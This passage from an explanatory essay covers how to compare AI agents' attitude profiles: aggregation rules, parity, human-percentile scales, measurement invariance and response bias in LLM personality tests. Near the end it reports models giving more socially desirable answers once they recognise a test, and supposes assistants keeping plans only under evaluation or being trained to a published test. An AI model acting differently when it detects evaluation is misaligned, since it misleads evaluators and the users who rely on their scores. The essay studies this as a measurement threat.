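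Counting the components on which each profile scores higher is less helpful for the four attitudes, because ties are common with an even number of components. A and B, for example, tie at two each. When there is no complete ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other, or else for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) goes further and compares optimisation programs without forcing them into a complete order.

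### Sen's way out

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that we can also escape Arrow's result by adding to the rankings information that connects one component's scale with another's. Knowing the size of the differences within each component isn't enough. If every component has its own arbitrary zero and unit, both kinds of change in the table of sums, products and minimums are legitimate, and at least one of them can alter the ranking that each rule produces.

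He was writing about people's welfare, where the question is whether a policy helps one person more than it harms another. We can add up gains and losses if we can compare them between people, and we can look at whoever is worst off if we can compare levels. Similarly, we can use a weighted sum of a profile's components once we know how much intention is worth a point of belief. To compare agents by their lowest component, we need to know whether one agent's beliefs are at a lower level than another's intentions.

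We still need a source for the exchange rates between attitudes. A company could supply one for a particular job. If it would accept an assistant that makes two more factual errors a week in return for one fewer abandoned booking, it has an exchange rate between accurate beliefs and commitment.

### Better, worse, equal or on a par

Suppose we have thought about A and B as carefully as we can and don't think either is the better agent overall. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that they still may not be equally good. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to A, such as raising its knowledge from 7 to 7.1, would make it better than B. But most people who couldn't choose between them before wouldn't regard such a small change as decisive.

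Chang also argues that A and B are comparable, although B is neither better than A, worse nor equal. She calls this fourth relation being *on a par*. Her argument starts with a worse version of A, with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 3. B dominates this version, so the two are comparable. We then improve it in small steps, one component at a time, until it matches A. Chang thinks that such a small step can't make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, B is still comparable with A.

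The argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. John Broome instead proposes that "better than" is vague. On his view, it is indeterminate in a range of cases whether A is better than B, and there is no fourth relation.

I doubt test results could decide between Chang and Broome, but both give a reason not to report a tie. A buyer who believes two agents are equal should pay a little extra for one of them if it is improved, however slightly. A buyer who thinks they are on a par, or that it is indeterminate whether one is better, can ignore a slight improvement and choose based on what the agent is for.

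### Human percentiles as a common scale

Google DeepMind has proposed a way to put different abilities on one scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

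An evaluator would first give a system many tests of each faculty, using questions that its developers haven't seen and that an outside party has checked. A large sample of adults, representative of those with at least an upper-secondary education, would then take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these people that it outperforms.

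Percentiles solve the problem of units. Raw scores of 45 on a memory test and 96 on a vision test can't be compared directly, but the 16th percentile is clearly higher than the 2nd. Percentiles therefore let us compare levels across faculties, as we must to use the minimum. Burnell and colleagues use the minimum implicitly when they single out systems that are above the median, or in the 99th percentile, on all ten faculties. They reason that a serious weakness in one faculty would probably prevent a system from doing some things that most people can do. They acknowledge, though, that researchers still have to establish how each faculty affects performance in real work.

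*A Definition of AGI* (2025) also divides intelligence into ten domains, but reports a total score: 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. It describes rapid progress and critical deficits, especially in storing long-term memories. If the ten domains have equal weight, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, but it would fail a test that required an above-median score in every domain.

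Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair correlated at 0.5, the formula that Pinasco and colleagues use gives one in eleven. A system could therefore fail this test and still have a better profile than a typical person, who is above average at some things and below average at others.

Converting scores to percentiles doesn't justify adding them. Suppose one system is at the 50th percentile for reasoning and the 99th for memory, while another is at the 80th for both. The second has the higher average percentile, 80 against 74.5. But if human scores follow a normal distribution, the first system is 0 and 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, the second is 0.84 above it on both, and the first has the higher average. Human scores cluster near the middle of the distribution, so moving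 from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes a much smaller improvement than moving from the 89th to the 99th.

The scale also depends on how much people vary. Suppose adults average 98 out of 100 at recognising everyday objects, with a standard deviation of 1, and 60 on a memory test, with a standard deviation of 15. A system that scores 96 and 45 is at about the 2nd percentile for object recognition and the 16th for memory. Object recognition looks like its greater weakness, although it misses only four objects in a hundred. Percentiles also can't distinguish two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample, however far apart their scores are.

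The percentiles would change with a different sample or different rules about tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, but point out that if it can search the internet, a test of its memory for history measures how well it searches instead. They also accept that some machine abilities, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it, have no human equivalent. The comparison assumes that a test measures the same faculty in a machine as in a person.

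Burnell and colleagues' three profiles are hypothetical. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to create good tests for these abilities.

All ten faculties are abilities. The framework comes closest to intention with prospective memory, which is remembering to do what one had planned. Burnell and colleagues treat propensities, such as willingness to take risks, as a separate subject that also needs measuring. We could still use human norms for an attitude profile by giving people and systems the same choices and interruptions to their plans. But a percentile for an attitude would show only how unusual an agent is. An assistant's owner might prefer it to be at the 60th percentile for sticking to its plans rather than the 99th, where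 it would be more stubborn than almost anyone.

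## Do the scores mean the same thing in different systems?

To place a machine at the 16th percentile for memory, we have to assume that the test measures memory in the machine, as it does in people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares careless use of human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean what it means in a person.

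A test has measurement invariance if two systems with the same level of a property have the same chance of each result, whatever kind of system they are. If $X$ is the result, $\xi$ is the true level of the property and $g$ is the kind of system, the condition is:

$$P(X\mid \xi,g)=P(X\mid \xi)$$

### One item in two formats

Suppose two travel assistants are equally committed to their plans. Assistant A books flights by sending text commands, while Assistant B has to click on a picture of a web page. We give both the same three items and use the basic item response curve with a slope of 1. Each assistant has a commitment of 1:

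| Item | Difficulty for A | Difficulty for B | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly cheaper flight appears | −1 | −1 | 88% | 88% |
| The user asks for a matching hotel | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| The booking site crashes, but another site works | 0 | 2 | 73% | 27% |

B does worse on the last item because it often clicks the wrong button on an unfamiliar site. A tester who used only this item and assumed it was equally hard for both systems would put B's commitment at −1 instead of 1. This is differential item functioning, in which systems with equal levels of a component have different chances of passing an item.

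We can detect the problem here because the first two items act as anchors, which put both assistants on a common scale. If clicking had made all three items harder by the same amount, B's results would look exactly like weaker commitment. We would then have to change the format, for example by letting B send text commands too.

Translation can also change how hard an item is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 language models on maths problems in 11 languages and on MMLU questions in seven. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors, to allow for some languages being harder overall. They traced the remaining differences to particular items that became easier or harder in translation. The difficulty rankings of the maths problems had a correlation of 0.72 between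 German and Russian, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

Testers can remove some of these effects in advance. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts, for agents that operate a web browser, the kinds of task found in a children's intelligence test. In the block task, the agent chooses numbered labels instead of having to click in the right place, so its errors are more likely to come from its reasoning.

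### What each level of invariance permits

Psychologists usually test invariance with a simple model of each answer:

$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer to item $i$ when the property is at zero on its scale, the loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer changes as the property rises, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* (Cintron, Matthay and McCoach, 2023) describes three levels of measurement invariance, each including the one before it. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* adds that comparing correlations requires the second level.

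| Level | What must match | What we can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same components | Which components the systems have, but not their scores |
| Metric | The loadings too | How components are related, such as whether accurate beliefs go with stable ones |
| Scalar | The intercepts too | Average scores, and so which system is higher |

Celsius and kelvin thermometers have metric invariance without scalar invariance. A degree is the same size on both, so we can compare a rise of 10 on one with a rise of 10 on the other. But their zeros differ, so we can't compare the readings directly. A room at 280 kelvin is about 13 degrees colder than one at 20 Celsius, even though its reading is higher. Similarly, the item about the crashed site has the same slope for both assistants but not the same difficulty.

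At a fourth level, the leftover variation $\varepsilon_i$ must also match. According to *Harmonisation of assessments of attention, social, emotional, and behaviour problems*, most studies skip this level because it doesn't affect comparisons of averages.

Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Measurement Invariance* that exact invariance is rare even among people. They describe a study in which researchers couldn't meaningfully compare soldiers' stress scores from before and after a war, because the same answers indicated a different level of stress afterward. A developer who compares an assistant before and after an update could have the same problem.

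Many researchers therefore accept approximate invariance. Cintron and colleagues analysed the answers of 30,215 American adults to a depression questionnaire, dividing the adults into 16 groups by age, gender, race and education. Between groups, 24% of the loadings and 5% of the intercepts differed. Cintron and colleagues judged the groups comparable because both figures were below a benchmark of 25%. *GYROval (2026)* reports that some cross-cultural researchers reject the requirement of strict invariance, which a well-known index of human values doesn't meet.

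Demanding more of AI tests than of accepted human tests would be unreasonable. But the 25% tolerance comes from simulations in which the same items measured the same components in every group. That assumption is much less certain when comparing a person with a computer program than when comparing two groups of Americans.

### A planner, a learning agent, a language model and a person

Suppose we want to know whether each of four delivery drivers believes that a bridge is closed:

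| Driver | How we could find out | What else could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner | Read its stored formulas | Whether the symbol "bridge" is connected to this bridge |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | Show it a closure sign and see whether it turns off early | Poor vision, or a habit learned from past rewards |
| Language model | Ask it, or use a probe on its activations | The wording, or a tendency to agree |
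| Person | Ask her | Insincerity, or a lapse of attention |

The planner can't answer in English unless we add software to translate the question, and then a wrong answer might come from a translation error. The learning agent may store only a value for each turning, as in the earlier umbrella example. If so, it has no separate belief about the bridge for the test to measure, and configural invariance fails. Its entry for belief should then be blank, because a zero would suggest that we had measured its beliefs and found them all wrong.

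The usual statistical methods need a population of each kind of system because they estimate loadings from differences between individuals, which a single planner can't provide. Language models are plentiful, but Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard derive from a few base models, so it is unclear what a representative sample would be.

We can create the differences ourselves when we can alter the software. We could add the closure to the planner's formulas, train the language model on reports of it, let the learning agent drive to the barrier, and tell the person. If all four then take the other route, we have some evidence that the item responds to the same state in each. This works better for plain beliefs than for degrees of confidence, because we can't ensure that training on reports and driving to the barrier make two systems equally sure.

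### Can formulas, activations and answers measure one property?

A functionalist would say yes, because a state's causes and effects make it a belief, whatever it is made of. A formula in the planner and a pattern of activations in the language model can both be the belief that the bridge is closed if evidence of the closure produces them and they make the system take another route. The person's answer is evidence of a state with the same role. Similarly, we can use mercury, electrical resistance or infrared light to measure the same property, temperature.

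We trust different kinds of thermometer to measure the same thing because their readings agree and physics explains why. But three methods of scoring knowledge in Google's Gemma gave 0.375, 0.625 and 1 for a single fact about a bus. If methods disagree that much within one model, we can't assume that a probe in one system and an answer from another measure the same thing.

Functionalists also have to specify what role a state must play to count as a belief. A thermostat may qualify if a belief only has to carry information and guide action, but perhaps only people and some animals do if it also has to cause surprise when it turns out to be false and fade with disuse. Sühr and colleagues stress that psychologists based their concepts on human behaviour, which depends on having a body and a social life, so a concept may not transfer even if the test scores look similar.

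The answer may also depend on what sort of thing a test measures. At the University of Bamberg's 2026 workshop *Towards a Measurement Theory for Consciousness Science*, Riet van Bork contrasted the view that a mental attribute is a common cause of many behaviours with the view that it is a network of behaviours, thoughts and feelings that affect one another. If belief is a common cause, different methods could detect it in different systems, but if it is a network, a system with different connections may have nothing that corresponds to human belief. Another speaker, Megan Peters, argued that researchers should first find out whether consciousness is a cluster of properties that supports generalisations across very different systems, a question that also arises for belief.

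The case that scores measure the same property in different systems seems strongest for accuracy. Once we agree that a planner and a person each have a belief about the bridge, we can check both beliefs against the same bridge. Stability is harder to compare, because arguments can change a person's mind but may have no effect on a planner that accepts only sensor readings.

### Which system is the profile about?

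"The language model" can refer to several different things. Here are invented results for one network in four arrangements:

| Unit tested | Correct beliefs about today's flights | Plans kept until tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 31 of 100 | 0 of 20 |
| Model with a search tool and a memory file | 96 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| The same, told to play a carefree backpacker | 95 of 100 | 6 of 20 |
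| Three copies that share a file and book one leg each | 96 of 100 | 19 of 20 |

The bare model can't keep a plan overnight because nothing carries over to its next conversation. The memory file lets the plan carry over, so a tester scoring intention has to decide whether the file is part of the agent. In the last row, no copy has a plan for the whole trip. Testing one copy would miss an intention that we might reasonably attribute to the group, just as testing one drone can miss what a swarm can do. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory (2025)* uses an even larger unit, treating an agentic system as an interaction between people, AI agents and their surroundings.

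A persona may not change the whole profile. When Shen and colleagues told models to act like children of particular ages, most still answered as well as they could, and their scores didn't rise steadily with the requested age. More detailed instructions worked better in the stronger commercial models, but affected language more than working memory or visual reasoning. So a tester can't assume that a model told to act like a six-year-old has a six-year-old's profile.

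The results also depend on whether researchers treat each model as one individual or treat repeated runs of one model as a population. The first method shows how models differ, and the second shows how much one model varies. A correlation between belief and intention scores could be strong across models but absent across runs of one model.

### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

The choice of a boundary is one step in a broader argument by Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They then argue that we have to make a choice before we can apply any of these conditions:

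1. **Boundary.** Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a neural network, we could draw the line around the whole network or around its last few layers.
2. **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its movement. To establish this formally, we need a causal model, and the choice of variables can determine whether the model contains an agent.
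3. **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if its goal were 20°. We need some principle for dismissing that goal as trivial.
4. **Adaptation.** A program with a fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but its rule never changes. Whether it adapts depends on which kind of change we count.

A reference frame is a set of these four choices. Since each condition depends on one of these choices, Abel and colleagues conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

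*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency (2026)* objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes instead that agency requires a particular class of information processing. Abel and colleagues could reply that someone still has to decide which parts of the world make up the system doing the processing.

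The argument shows that we need to make choices, but some may be better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might prefer the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations, as in Dennett's stance. By that standard, we can ascribe the goal of 20° to a working thermostat but not to the broken one.

Some of the dependence also comes from asking a yes-or-no question. We can measure someone's height without choosing a cut-off for being tall. Similarly, a profile can report separately how much a program's outputs change with its inputs and how much its rule changes with experience, without anyone deciding which counts as adaptation. Whoever builds the profile still has to choose a boundary for the system, because every score has to be a score for something. They also have to choose how to describe the system's goals, since Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about such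 descriptions applies to graded scores too.

### What happens to human tests in language models

Sühr and colleagues illustrate a failure of invariance with a personality item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Psychologists use it to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the differences in their answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%, so the model's answers evidently depended mostly on something else.

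A large study of newer models suggests what that might be. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", to separate a trait from a habit of answering towards one end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, if $F$ is the answer to the first statement and $R$ the answer to the second:

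$$\text{trait}=3+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \text{bias}=\frac{F+R}{2}-3$$

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Anxiety (trait) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Model that tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

This model would look rather anxious on a test with only the first statement and rather calm on a test with only the second.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality test to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their average answers to the two kinds of statement. For anxiety and related feelings, $\rho$ was 0.68 among models and −0.82 among people, so bias accounted for 84% of the differences among models and 9% among people. Across all five traits, the share was 81–90% for models and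 9–16% for people.

The large share of the differences due to bias could simply mean that the models had similar traits, but the bias was also larger than in people. It was smaller in commercial models than in open ones, though the profiles of leading models such as GPT-5.4 still changed noticeably depending on which statements Meyer and colleagues used.

They found the same problem in tasks where models chose between gambles. If the risky option is always labeled B, a tendency to answer B looks like a preference for risk. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models' answers seemed consistent when all the items pointed the same way, but not when half were reversed. A profile of desires based on choices is therefore open to the same error unless the tester varies the order of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did.

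*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses (2026)* reports that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between 50 models on 45 human questionnaires. It also cites earlier findings that models can have stable profiles. Neither result settles whether the profiles are real, since a habit of agreeing would also produce stable profiles and could affect scores on many questionnaires at once.

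All this evidence concerns personality, risk and similar traits, so it doesn't show that tests of belief or intention fail in the same way. But it is a good reason to check those tests before using them to compare a model with a person.

### Wording, framing and recognised tests

A score can also change with the language of the test. *AIPsychoBench (2025)* tested models in eight languages and found that scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% in 43 of 112 categories.

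Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, reduce a score when it varies with wording. They ask each question in five ways, then subtract 0.7 times the standard deviation from the average score. GPT-5.2 Pro averaged 0.867 on one item, with a standard deviation of 0.139, so its final score on that item was 0.769.

The model's answers about itself were fairly steady across these rewordings, and asking it to play a conscious being changed its overall score by only 0.011. But its description of itself shifted when prompts emphasized or downplayed its nature, and it failed all four tests that changed the conditions in such ways. A score can therefore stay stable under rewording and still depend on framing. The trial was small, with three questions, and GPT-5.2 Pro graded its own answers.

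Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models (2026)* describes a 2024 finding that models' answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they saw more items from a questionnaire. The effect was larger in more capable models. If an assistant sticks to its plans only when it detects an evaluation, its intention score won't predict what it does for customers.

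Once a test is published, developers can train a system, deliberately or not, to do well on its questions or scoring rubric. The system's score may then rise without any change in the attitude the test is supposed to measure. Testers can keep some items secret and compare the results with behaviour in ordinary use, although secrecy makes it harder for others to check their work.

### What a report must state

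Hughes and Nguyen summarise their results on a short card that lists the system, the date, the tests they ran, the tests they didn't run, and the main threats to validity. They give no overall estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro because they hadn't checked how far its style might sway human judges. An attitude profile could come with a similar card. Here is an invented one for a travel assistant:

| What to state | Example |
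|---|---|
| Unit | Model version and date; search tool and memory file included; no persona; one agent |
| Frame | The file counts as part of the agent and the booking sites don't; the goal is the user's stated trip |
| Source of each score | Beliefs from answers and a probe, which agreed on 91% of claims; intentions from behaviour |
| Items and format | 200 claims and 60 interruptions, in English text; option order varied; 7 answers discarded |
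| Effect of wording | Belief accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83 across five wordings |
| Invariance | Tested against two other assistants; loadings match; 4 items removed because their difficulty differed |
| Exposure | 40 items unpublished; the assistant mentioned being tested in 3% of runs |
| Missing evidence | No human comparison; desire not scored |

The row on invariance must also list which comparisons the tests support. If the remaining items have matching intercepts as well as loadings across the three assistants, we could use this card to rank the assistants on those items, but not to say that any of them is more committed than a person. If another developer's card describes a bare model with no memory file, a difference between that model and one of these assistants in how long they keep their plans may be due only to the missing file.
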